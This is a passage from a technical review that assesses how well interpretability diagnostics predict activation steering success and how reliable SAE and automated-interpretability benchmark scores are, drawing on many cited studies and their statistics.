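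For noise alone to lower the correlation from 0.86 to 0.18, random error would have to make up about 96% of the variance in the steering effects, by the correction for attenuation, which is hard to believe. But the estimate of 0.18 is very uncertain. The upper end of its interval is 0.65, and random error would need to make up only about 43% of the variance to lower the correlation that far. Vectors built from three or four prompts might well be that noisy. The confounds that Billa removed could therefore account for a large part of the difference, but the data are not enough to show that they account for all of it.

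Controlled families represent only concepts that have two opposite answers, each a single token, and enough everyday examples to fill four templates. About half of them are physical properties of objects, such as size, speed, hardness and weight. A practitioner's next concept may be a writing style or a habit of flattery, with its own number of examples and its own possible answers. The diagnostic then has to work despite the differences that Billa treats as confounds. Yet Billa cites only the correlations over controlled families to support the go/no-go advice for someone with a new concept.

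The controlled families came after the first comparison across concepts had found almost no relationship (0.18). Improving a design is legitimate, and the paper reports the 0.18 openly. But the abstract says only that the diagnostic predicts steering at 0.86 to 0.91, so someone who reads no further won't learn about the earlier result.

Two further experiments would help separate the explanations. In one, researchers would start from the controlled families and change one feature at a time, for instance by allowing ten answers instead of two or by building the vector from only four prompts. If the correlation drops sharply with few prompts but holds with more answers, practitioners would know that they mainly need more examples. In the other, someone who has not seen the results would write 25 new families under the same rules, which is feasible because Billa released the originals. That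 would test the correlation on new concepts of the same kind. Researchers could also keep the concepts varied and adjust for the confounds statistically, as Bhattarai and Alhanai do when they relate other diagnostics to steerability.

### Low scores outside the controlled families

Within the controlled families, steering reliably failed when A_lin was very low. Results on other tasks show that this depends on the kind of steering vector. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, on six models. The vectors were again differences of means, but between prompts with worked examples of the task and prompts without any. Nadaf counted steering as successful if the model then gave the right answer more than 10% of the time. The logit lens counted as successful if, at some layer, its top ten tokens included the right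 answer for more than 10% of prompts.

| | Steering succeeded | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens succeeded | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens failed | 10 | 1 |

Steering worked in 58 of the 61 cases where the logit lens succeeded, but also in 10 of the 11 where it failed. On the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the correct first letter was among the top ten tokens for at most 4.7% of prompts, yet steering produced it 96% of the time. A_lin requires the correct token to rank first, so it would have been at most 0.047, and someone following Billa's rule would have decided against steering.

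Nadaf suggests that these vectors carry an instruction, such as "give the first letter", instead of an answer. They work best when added in early layers, and the remaining layers then compute the answer. Billa's vectors push the model towards a particular word and work mainly in late layers, where the output step can read them. A low A_lin may therefore mean that a vector can't push the model towards an answer, but a vector might still get the model to compute one. The 72 cases come from only 12 tasks and three model families, so the proportions are uncertain, but one clear case is enough to show that a difference-of-means vector can work despite a low score.

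*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) reports a result that appears to support the rule. Liu studied "overthinking" in medical questions, where a model usually answers a question correctly but goes wrong in some long chains of reasoning. A probe could detect this pattern, but none of 29 configurations of linear steering reliably corrected it. Liu regards the peak A_lin of 58.6% as low, though it would be one of the highest scores on Billa's scale. The scales differ because overthinking has no correct next token, so Liu redefined A_lin to measure how well a threshold along one direction separates two groups. Guessing alone would score far above 0.1 on this measure. Liu's other evidence, which is closer to the original idea, is that at the layer with the highest score, the words that the output step associates with the direction are unrelated to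 overthinking or medicine.

Under Billa's framework, the model in such a case would represent the information, but not in a form the output step can read. Billa distinguishes these concepts from ones the model doesn't represent at all by training a small nonlinear network to recover the correct token. On geography, that network reached 100% accuracy, while the logit lens reached only 28%. The framework predicts that nonlinear methods could still steer such concepts, and Liu found that a learned nonlinear correction raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. This gives the explanation some support, but the result covers only one concept and was scored with a different measure.

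The score can also fail when the criterion changes. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* used A_lin to predict how the steering strength a model needs shifts between chat and agent tasks. Across four models, A_lin did far worse than predicting the average shift every time. The paper notes that this does not refute Billa's study, which made no claim about such shifts.

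## Studies that use dozens or hundreds of concepts

Billa tested A_lin on fewer than 30 families of prompts, most of which follow the same few templates. Other researchers have tested diagnostics and steering methods on 36 to 500 concepts, taken from existing datasets, automatic labels or longer lists of their own. Some of these sets include kinds of concept that Billa's families leave out. However, several of the studies compare SAEs or steering methods, so their sample size is not the number of concepts.

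### A signal-to-noise score on 38 datasets

Bhattarai and Alhanai drew their 38 datasets from three collections. Twenty-six describe personas, such as agreeableness, narcissism or a desire not to have one's memory erased, and come from a collection of questions that a language model wrote. Seven come from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test on topics such as mental health, illegal activities and privacy. The other five contain true and false statements about subjects such as logic, ethics and fictional characters. Across six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the signal-to-noise ratio has a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with steerability.

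This figure combines differences between layers with differences between datasets, because each dataset appears once for every layer. A practitioner may want to know which layer to steer for a given concept, or which concepts steer well at a given layer. The paper separates these questions by subtracting each dataset's average from both measures, which leaves only the differences between layers, or each layer's average, which leaves only the differences between datasets. Pearson's r is 0.74 in both cases, while Spearman's ρ is 0.56 for layers and 0.72 for datasets. The score therefore helps predict which concepts will steer well. With a correlation of 0.74 over 38 datasets, the prediction interval for a new dataset with an average score is about ±1.4 standard deviations, roughly a third narrower than without the score.

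The paper's narrow interval for Qwen3-14B, 0.72 to 0.82, comes from 5,000 bootstrap samples, each drawn from the data with replacement and used to recompute the correlation. The paper doesn't state whether the bootstrap redrew whole datasets or single pairs of dataset and layer, but the result for intrinsic dimension in Llama-3.2-3B is a strong hint. Spearman's ρ there is 0.05, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.12. An interval of about ±0.06 around zero corresponds to roughly 1,060 independent points, and 38 datasets times the model's 28 layers make 1,064. The bootstrap therefore probably redrew pairs, which is pseudo-replication. Redrawing whole datasets might give something closer to 0.60 to 0.87, the interval for 38 independent datasets. Even that could be too narrow, because some of the datasets are closely related. One measures risk aversion and another risk seeking, and three measure a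 desire to persuade people to be more honest, more helpful or less harmful.

A steering vector can also get a high steerability score just because it is long. The steering strength multiplies the vector at its original length, so a vector twice as long produces about twice the slope even if its direction is no better. Since the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio is the vector's squared length, length alone could produce a correlation between the ratio and steerability. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the numerator separately on the persona datasets. Its correlation with steerability is 0.60 to 0.72 in the four Qwen and Gemma models, but −0.03 and 0.12 in the two Llama models, where the full ratio still reaches 0.70 and 0.65. Length therefore can't be the whole explanation. Someone could measure its contribution in the Qwen and Gemma models by scaling all vectors to the same length before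 steering.

The paper also reports the correlations for each collection separately:

| Datasets | Number | Signal-to-noise ratio, range over six models | Intrinsic dimension, range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | 26 | 0.58 to 0.81 | −0.29 to −0.07 |
| Safety | 7 | 0.77 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.62 |
| Truthfulness | 5 | 0.69 to 0.86 | 0.19 to 0.55 |

The correlation between steerability and intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions the activation differences occupy, changes sign between collections. A researcher with only the persona datasets would have concluded that concepts steer slightly better when intrinsic dimension is low, and a researcher with only the safety datasets would have concluded the opposite. The signal-to-noise ratio correlates clearly and positively with steerability in all three collections, which is better evidence that the relationship generalizes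 than a high correlation over all 38 datasets together.

However, these correlations don't separate layers from datasets, and with only seven safety datasets, much of the variation may come from layers. For seven independent datasets, a correlation of 0.83 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.97. The 38 datasets cover much more varied topics than Billa's, but they all use multiple-choice questions, so the study provides no evidence about text that a model writes freely.

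### The same score in an artificial setting

To explain why the signal-to-noise ratio predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the correct direction. One direction represents the concept, and its average strength differs between the positive and negative groups. Another 20 to 120 background directions are active at random in each example. They measured the cosine between the difference of means and the concept direction. Over 6,000 runs, the signal-to-noise ratio had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with this cosine, but only −0.33 with the number of active background directions and practically none with how much the directions overlap. The paper concludes that the ratio tracks whether the steering vector points in the right direction.

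Much of the 0.91 follows from arithmetic. Suppose each group has n examples, the background varies independently in the two groups, and T is the total variance within the groups. The concept contributes Δ² to the squared length of μ, and random background differences contribute about T/n. This makes the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) about Δ²/T + 1/n and π² about Δ²/(Δ² + T/n), and therefore

π² ≈ 1 − 1/(n · SNR).

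With 400 examples per group, as in the experiment, π is 0.41 at a ratio of 0.003, 0.87 at 0.01, and 0.99 at 0.1. A low score can therefore mean that the vector is mostly noise, in which case more examples would help. But once the ratio is well above 1/n, the direction is accurate, and increasing the ratio further can't improve steering through this mechanism.

In the real datasets, the two prompts in each pair share the same question, so μ should contain even less noise than the formula implies. If the real ratios are mostly well above 1/n, something other than finding the direction must explain why steerability keeps rising with the score. The artificial test also assumes that the concept is a single direction, and it has no model to steer, so it can't show that moving along the correct direction would change an output.

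### Earlier evidence from the same collection

Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, had already tested two geometric scores in 2025, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets from the same model-written collection. One score is the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual activation differences it was built from. The other measures how well the positive and negative activations separate along the vector. Steering was more reliable on datasets that scored higher on either measure.

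Bhattarai and Alhanai include the cosine score in their comparison and find correlations of 0.63 to 0.82 in their six models, so a result from one older model also holds in newer ones. It's less clear how well it holds for new concepts, because both studies rely heavily on the same collection of personas. Braun also chose these datasets partly because earlier work had found that steering works well on some and poorly on others. That mix may raise the correlation through range enhancement.

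For each behaviour, Braun also compares vectors from seven types of training prompt. These vectors point in clearly different directions but work about equally well, and datasets that steer well with one type of prompt tend to steer well with the others. In this collection, steerability seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the type of prompt, so researchers would learn more from adding behaviours than from adding prompt types.

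### One hundred and fifty instructions for a chatbot

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* tests steering on open-ended answers. Its 150 concepts are properties of a chatbot's response, with 50 at each of three levels. The low level covers form, such as writing in uppercase or in exactly two sentences. The middle level covers manner, such as sarcasm or an explicit warning, and the high level covers personas, topics and overall framing. The researchers combined each concept with 50 everyday prompts, three small models, two kinds of steering vector and a range of steering strengths, which produced 1.4 million answers.

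A language model then judged whether each answer lacked the concept, expressed it coherently or had become incoherent. On a sample of 600 answers, its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators (Cohen's κ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Steering succeeded in the following percentages of cases:

| Model | Steering vector | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
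| Qwen3-1.7B | Difference of means | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Probe | 7% | 13% | 13% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference of means | 12% | 30% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Probe | 15% | 30% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Difference of means | 9% | 21% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Probe | 10% | 25% | 22% |

The rates are low partly because they include strengths that were too weak or too strong. Even so, low-level concepts have the lowest rate in every row. The researchers infer that steering vectors capture abstract concepts better than surface features, but this depends on how they define the levels. They count mentioning music or physics as a high-level concept, although a model can do this with a single word. Many low-level concepts require counting or exact wording, such as "response with exactly 3 bullet points". The researchers kept such cases, even ones that seemed impossible to steer, because they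 wanted the data for a predictor to include failures as well as successes. A list with different low-level concepts could reverse the order.

The predictor itself is a set of decision trees that receives measurements from the first few steered tokens and predicts how the full answer will turn out. The researchers trained it on 120 concepts and tested it both on new prompts for those concepts and on 30 concepts it had never encountered. They report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the three outcomes and then averages over the outcomes. For difference-of-means vectors, the results were:

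| Information given to the predictor | Familiar concepts, new prompts | New concepts |
|---|---|---|
| All measurements | 0.80 to 0.81 | 0.69 to 0.72 |
| Only how steering moves the activations | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.72 |
| Only the vector's length and the steering strength | 0.68 to 0.78 | 0.52 to 0.64 |

The ranges cover the three models. In Llama-3.2-3B, a predictor given only length and strength reaches 0.78 on familiar concepts, almost as much as the 0.80 with all measurements, but only 0.64 on new concepts. It had probably learned which lengths and strengths work for particular concepts. A study that held out prompts but not concepts would not have shown this drop.

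A score of about 0.7 on new concepts is useful. If a researcher tries only the 20 strengths that the predictor ranks as most promising, the search finds about 98% of the successes that an exhaustive search finds, with about 11% of the generated text. But the predictor misclassifies between 20% and 37% of successful attempts as too weak. The 30 new concepts were also chosen at random from the same list as the other 120, so the test supports conclusions about other concepts that the same researchers might have listed. None of the 150 concerns deception, and the closest to flattery is opening an answer by praising the question.

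### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

Wang and colleagues asked whether the SAEs whose features are easiest to interpret are also the best for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five architectures and six levels of sparsity (how many features are active at once). To score a feature's interpretability, they had a language model write a description of it from example passages, then predict which of 14 other passages activate it. An SAE's interpretability score is the average accuracy of these predictions over 100 of its features, and its steering score is the average *AxBench* rating for the same 100 features.

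The SAEs' interpretability and steering scores have a Kendall's τ of 0.30, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Here, the more interpretable SAE also steers better in about 65% of pairs. For normally distributed scores, this τ would correspond to a Pearson correlation of about 0.45. The 4,005 pairs come from 90 SAEs, so the sample size is 90.

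The relationship between interpretability and steering also varies with sparsity. Among the 15 SAEs with the fewest active features, τ is 0.54, while among the 15 in the group with the second-most active features it is −0.22. With 15 SAEs, chance alone can produce values of about ±0.37, so the first result is fairly clear and the second may be noise. A researcher who studied only very sparse SAEs would have concluded that interpretability is a reasonable guide to steering.

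The design is nested because the 100 features come from the SAE itself. Easy concepts could inflate τ by raising both scores, while noise in the two benchmarks would lower it.

The paper then selects the features that most change the model's next-token probabilities. With these features, the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B rises from 0.133 to 0.328 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the other two models also improve. After selection, τ falls to −0.07, with an interval of −0.20 to 0.07. The paper interprets this to mean that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears.

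The second analysis includes all 90 SAEs with the same interpretability scores as the first, so the spread of the predictor is unchanged. This makes u exactly 1, and Thorndike's Case 2 correction for range restriction has no effect, even though selecting features that steer well should reduce the variation in steering.

The second analysis uses a different criterion, the percentage gain over the same SAE's steering score before selection, rather than the score after selection. Suppose one SAE improves from 0.10 to 0.25 and a more interpretable one from 0.20 to 0.50. Both gain 150%, so interpretability has no relationship with the gain, but the more interpretable SAE's final score is still twice as high. A τ near zero for the gain is therefore compatible with a positive τ for the final score. If more interpretable SAEs score higher before selection, and interpretability has no relationship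 with the proportional gain, one would expect them to score higher after selection too.

Noise may also have lowered the second τ. The researchers tried several subsets of features for each SAE, some with only one feature in each direction of change, and kept the subset that steered best. A gain that depends on so few features can vary widely by chance. The interpretability score is still an average over 100 features, most of which may not be in the chosen subset.

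A direct test would correlate the interpretability of the selected features with their own steering scores. Wang and colleagues could also correlate the two scores across their roughly 9,000 individual features, before and after selection. Range restriction would matter in that analysis, because selection would leave mostly features that steer.

### Tests of earlier claims about SAEs

Two benchmarks from 2025 used large sets of concepts to test claims that rested on much less evidence. Wu and colleagues built *AxBench* because earlier comparisons of steering covered few methods and few tasks. They drew 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and tested each method on detecting a concept in a text and on steering towards it. The detection score, AUROC, is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. The averages over both models are:

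| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

On this evidence, SAEs are a poor choice for either detection or steering if labelled examples are available. The results are also evidence against using detection to predict how well a method steers. Linear probes are among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing the SAE feature that detects the concept best, instead of the one with the matching label, raises the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowers the steering score.

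Across all nine methods the study tested on both tasks, the Spearman correlation between the two averages is 0.33, and Fisher's formula gives an interval of −0.42 to 0.82. The comparison of the two SAE features is stronger evidence because it holds the type of method constant and covers 500 concepts for each layer.

Later results are more favourable to SAEs. Wang and colleagues report that a feature-selection method from other researchers raises the average steering score of their SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.233, and that their own method raises it to 0.328. Difference-of-means vectors scored 0.178 and 0.297 at the two layers that *AxBench* tested in this model, though on different concepts. But the higher SAE averages cover only features selected because they steer well, so they don't help someone who needs to steer towards one particular concept.

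In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues examined the claim that SAE features make better probes. Bricken and colleagues (2024) had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 classification datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a sentence is grammatical. They compared SAE probes with five standard methods, including under difficult conditions such as few examples or wrong labels.

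The study's main test simulates a practitioner who tries every available method on validation data and keeps the best. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance would fall slightly. SAE probes also did not improve average performance when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced.

The study also shows how the earlier claim could have arisen. SAE probes beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets when both read only the last token. They won on 19.6% when they could use every token and the standard methods still used only the last, but on just 8.7% when both could use every token. These percentages match one, nine and four wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper gives the size of this subset as 60. With 46 datasets, the confidence interval around 8.7% runs from about 2% to 21%. SAE probes may have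 a real advantage on a minority of datasets, and Bricken and colleagues may have used one of them. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to that dataset.

In one of their examples, an SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, the AUROC dropped to 0.64, and the feature was not active at all on the French phrase. Adding hundreds of other English concepts would not have revealed how narrow this feature is.

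### Features sampled from a dictionary

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) comes closer to sampling from a defined population. After removing features that are almost never or almost always active, Duan sampled 300 features from an SAE for each of four models instead of choosing concepts. The validation criterion is how cleanly a feature steers. A feature steers cleanly if it changes the output in the same way in different texts and disturbs few other features relative to the size of its effect.

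Duan predicts how cleanly a feature steers from properties that can be measured without steering, such as how many other features point in similar directions, how often features are active together and which tokens a feature directly promotes. Together, these properties predict clean steering better than a feature's frequency or its typical strength alone. The relationship is clear in GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B but weak in Gemma-2-2B.

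Duan also tested the predictions on new text, with features not used to train the predictor. In GPT-2-small, features predicted to be clean had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer other features than those predicted to be messy. In Pythia-70M, only the improvement in consistency was statistically clear, and in Llama-3.1-8B, only the reduction in disturbance was. Even with 300 features per model, the benefits that were statistically clear differed between models.

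Duan sampled the features, so ordinary statistics can justify a conclusion about the rest of the same dictionary. That conclusion is about side effects, however, and a feature can have few side effects while steering towards something nobody wants. The study also doesn't establish whether any feature in the dictionary corresponds to a concept such as deception.

### What the concept lists leave out

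A random sample of concepts represents only the list it came from. *AxBench* sampled its 500 concepts per layer from the labels on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features. Language models wrote most of those labels, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* rejected the list because many entries, such as "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems", are too specific to combine with ordinary prompts.

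An SAE's labels also depend on its training text. Wang and colleagues used text that included research papers, code and educational material, and their examples include gravitational lensing, fractional differential equations and the phrase "as a function of". Sampling 10,000 labels instead of 100 would cover this vocabulary more completely, but it would not make the vocabulary more like the behaviours that worry a safety team.

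The other lists have different gaps:

| Source of concepts | Studies | What the list favours |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written personas | Bhattarai and Alhanai; *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* | Opinions and traits that fit a question with two possible answers |
| SAE labels | Wu and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | Words and topics that are common in the text used for training or labelling |
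| Existing classification datasets | Kantamneni and colleagues | Properties that someone had already labelled for another purpose |
| Researchers' own list | *When is Your LLM Steerable?* | Visible properties of a chatbot's answer |

In a typical persona question, the model reads a statement such as "It's important to treat others with kindness and compassion" and answers whether it would say this. A vector that changes these answers may not change how the model treats anyone. The format suits concepts that a model can state as an opinion, but it is less suited to deception, which often consists of hiding what one thinks.

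Larger collections also make it harder to check each concept. Billa could inspect all 25 controlled families by hand, but few researchers will do that for 500 concepts. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, which labels texts as written by a person or a chatbot, the chatbot's texts more often ended in a full stop, so a probe could score well by detecting the punctuation. In the dataset on grammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels.

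A large set can hide a failure on the concepts that matter most. Suppose five of 500 concepts are safety-critical, and the diagnostic's scores have a correlation of 0.90 with steering effects over the other 495. If the scores were unrelated to the effects for those five, but both were otherwise typical, the correlation over all 500 would fall only to about 0.89.

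## Experiments that test the measurements themselves

A study can cover 500 concepts and still find no correlation if its diagnostic scores the same concept differently each time. Several research groups have therefore repeated interpretability measurements while changing one condition at a time. Others have checked scores on data where they already knew the true features or concepts.

### Automated interpretability scores

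Automated interpretability scores, like the one that Wang and colleagues used, rate how well a description captures an SAE feature. One language model, the explainer, writes the description, and another, the scorer, tests it. For detection, the scorer has to use the description to tell ten passages that activate the feature from ten that don't. For simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature activates. For fuzzing, it checks whether highlighted words fit the description. For purity, it picks out the passages that express the concept, and the score is high if the feature activates most strongly on those.

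Using SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, van der Ben and colleagues computed all four scores for up to about 270 features per experiment. They compared four text corpora, five random draws of ten passages from the 100 that activate a feature most, two explainers, and four wordings of each description. The scorer stayed the same. For each condition, they report an intraclass correlation, the share of variance in the scores that comes from stable differences between features:

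| Condition varied (Pythia / Apertus) | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Except in fuzzing, rewording a description changes the scores fairly little, but a new draw of passages changes them a lot. For example, the explainer described one Pythia feature, which responds to algebra, in nearly the same words in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. On average, the ten Pythia features with the best detection scores in one draw include only about one of the top ten from another draw.

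Part of the instability in simulation scores affects all features at once. On Pythia, the average score was −0.12 in one draw and 0.52 in another. With 239 features, independent sampling would move the average by only about 0.02, so something common to all features must have changed, possibly the test passages. The intraclass correlation for draws counts this shift as error, even though the shift doesn't affect how features rank. Removing it, using the published means and standard deviations, would raise the correlation for simulation on Pythia from −0.02 to about 0.12, which is still very low.

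Differences between corpora are harder to interpret. A feature that responds to computer code should score differently on Wikipedia, and a researcher interested in code would not call that difference an error. But van der Ben and colleagues report that the instability persists between the Pile and C4, two corpora of general text.

### How many draws a detection score needs

With a reliability of 0.178 across draws, a detection score from one draw on Pythia could correlate with a perfectly measured criterion at 0.42 at most, the square root of the reliability. Averaging over k draws raises the reliability to

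kr / [1 + (k − 1)r],

the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula. Setting this to 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, gives

k = 0.75 × (1 − 0.178) / (0.178 × 0.25) = 13.9,

so a researcher would have to average 14 draws, which would raise the maximum correlation to 0.87. The confidence interval for the reliability, 0.126 to 0.232, corresponds to between 21 and 10 draws. On Apertus, where the reliability is 0.071, it would take 40.

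The detection score is also coarse. With 20 passages, changing one of the scorer's answers changes the score by 0.05, while the standard deviation between Pythia features within a draw is only about 0.06. More test passages per draw might therefore help as much as more draws. Neither would remove the error from using a single explainer or corpus.

### The share due to SAE architecture

Because researchers often use these scores to compare SAE architectures, Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variance comes from architecture and how much from the other four choices. Architecture accounts for 0% to 3% in seven of the eight combinations of score and model, and for 15% in the eighth, detection on Apertus. Random draws account for about half of the variance in simulation and over 60% in purity on both models. Corpus accounts for 60% of the variance in detection on Pythia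 and 46% on Apertus.

The shares for each score add up to about 100% without any share for the features themselves, so they only compare the five choices with one another. They also depend on which options the study included. Replacing the corpus of computer code with more web text would probably reduce the share for corpus, and more unusual architectures could increase the share for architecture. Each architecture has only one trained SAE per model, so a lucky training run would make its architecture look better than it is.

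Even the 15% may overstate the role of architecture. In the comparison of architectures on Apertus, the BatchTopK SAE has an average detection score of 0.70 and the other two have 0.62. But in the experiment on explainers, the same BatchTopK SAE averages only 0.62, apparently with the same corpus and explainer. This difference of 0.08 between experiments is as large as the difference between architectures.

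### Repeating a benchmark with new random seeds

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the scores in SAEBench, the suite by Karvonen and colleagues. These scores rank whole SAEs, so noise in single-feature scores partly averages out. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma-2-2B SAE with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation over these runs, the scores of two SAEs evaluated once each must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

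| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, five features | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
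| Spurious correlation removal, ten features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last two scores test whether removing a few SAE features has a specific effect. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers train a probe to recognise a profession using biased data, for instance data in which all the doctors are male. They then remove the SAE features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they train a probe for each of several professions and remove the features that matter most to one probe. The score is how much more accuracy that probe loses than the others do. With the usual ten features removed, TPP has a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.010. Two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.04, which is more than the mean score, to be told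 apart reliably.

The automated interpretability score is an average over 1,000 features, so it can be stable even when scores for single features are not. By default, each seed also selects a new random set of features. When Chanin kept the features fixed, the standard deviation on this SAE fell from 0.004 to 0.002, but on a smaller SAE for the same model it stayed at 0.003. Five runs are too few to tell how much of the noise comes from selecting different features.

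Changing the evaluation seed also can't reveal differences between training runs, because the SAE stays the same. Chanin therefore trained four similar SAE variants with three seeds each. For sparse probing with five datasets and one feature, differences between variants account for 5% of the variance and training seeds for 71%. Even if all variants were equally good, their three-seed averages would differ by chance, with a variance of about a third of the seed variance, or 24% of the total. The observed 5% is therefore no evidence of a real difference. With 113 datasets, the variants account for 27% and the seeds for 8%, so this version can detect differences between them.

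### Five datasets or 113

The larger probing suite builds on the datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, and Chanin considers it the most reliable of the audited scores. In a comparison of four very different SAEs, the differences between SAEs were 5.4 to 6.6 times as large as the fluctuations during training, compared with 2.8 to 4.2 times for the smaller suite. The larger suite has 113 datasets instead of 5, and it also uses cross-validation to tune each probe. If the noise were independent across datasets, the additional datasets would reduce its standard deviation by a factor of 4.8. In the table, the standard deviation falls by a factor of about nine for probes with one feature and only 1.5 for probes with five, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

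Reseeding doesn't appear to resample the datasets, since Chanin describes the repeated runs as evaluating the same SAE on the same data. The datasets are therefore a fixed facet, and the smallest reliable difference of 0.008 applies only to these 113. An SAE that beats another by more than that may not be better on other concepts.

That additional error could be much larger than the reseeding noise. Suppose the difference in accuracy between two SAEs varies from dataset to dataset with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the datasets were a random sample, the average difference would have to exceed 0.062 over five datasets, or 0.009 over 113, to be significant. With five datasets, the threshold from reseeding, 0.012, would be about a fifth of the correct value. Researchers could estimate this error without new experiments, because every evaluation already produces an accuracy for each dataset.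 They would only need to compute the difference between the SAEs on each dataset and report how much it varies.

### Concept vectors and their reference sample

The direction that represents a concept also depends on a sample. To find a concept activation vector, researchers train a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept, such as pictures of stripes, from randomly chosen reference examples. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) prove under mild assumptions that √N(β_N − β_∞) approaches a normal distribution with a fixed covariance matrix, where β_N is the vector from N reference examples and β_∞ is its limit as N grows. The variance of the vector is therefore proportional to 1/N. Experiments on images, tables, text and image-text data confirmed this, including for difference-of-means vectors.

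However, a score derived from the vector can remain unstable. The TCAV score is the share of inputs from a class, such as pictures of zebras, for which a small step along the concept vector makes the model more confident in that class. In most of the experiments, its variance stopped falling as N grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to inputs for which the step barely changes the model's confidence, so a tiny change in the vector can turn a slight increase into a slight decrease. If 20% of the inputs were like this and all switched together, the score would change by 0.20 however large N was. Averaging the score over s separate reference samples divides its variance by s.

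More reference examples also don't make up for a small set of concept examples. For a difference of means, if both sets are random samples, the total variance is

(variance of concept examples)/n + (variance of reference examples)/N,

where n is the number of concept examples. If the two variances are equal and n is 50, increasing N from 50 to infinity only halves the total. Wenkmann and Garreau treat the concept examples as fixed, so their result doesn't cover this error. They cite earlier work in which vectors for the same concept pointed in quite different directions when researchers took the examples from different datasets.

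### Scores that fall as SAEs improve

Chanin also checked whether the scores measure the quality of an SAE at all. In the simplest check, Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at regular intervals. Both versions of sparse probing and the automated interpretability score rose during training. TPP fell in all four SAEs when 50 or more features were removed. SCR fell in two of the four even when the usual ten features were removed.

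Chanin concludes that an untrained SAE would score higher on SCR and TPP than a trained one. But the published trends exclude the first 100 million tokens, so they only show that training after that point lowers the scores. This decline is evidence against the metrics only if the further training improves the SAE. It does reduce reconstruction error, but an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding meaningful features.

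To test the scores against a known truth, Chanin used SynthSAEBench-16k, which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, with 4,096 features each. An SAE's true quality is the average cosine between its directions and the best-matching true ones. The Spearman correlations with true quality were:

| Score | Few features | More features | Most features |
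|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single true features (1, 4 or 16 SAE features) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing for combinations of true features (1, 4 or 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
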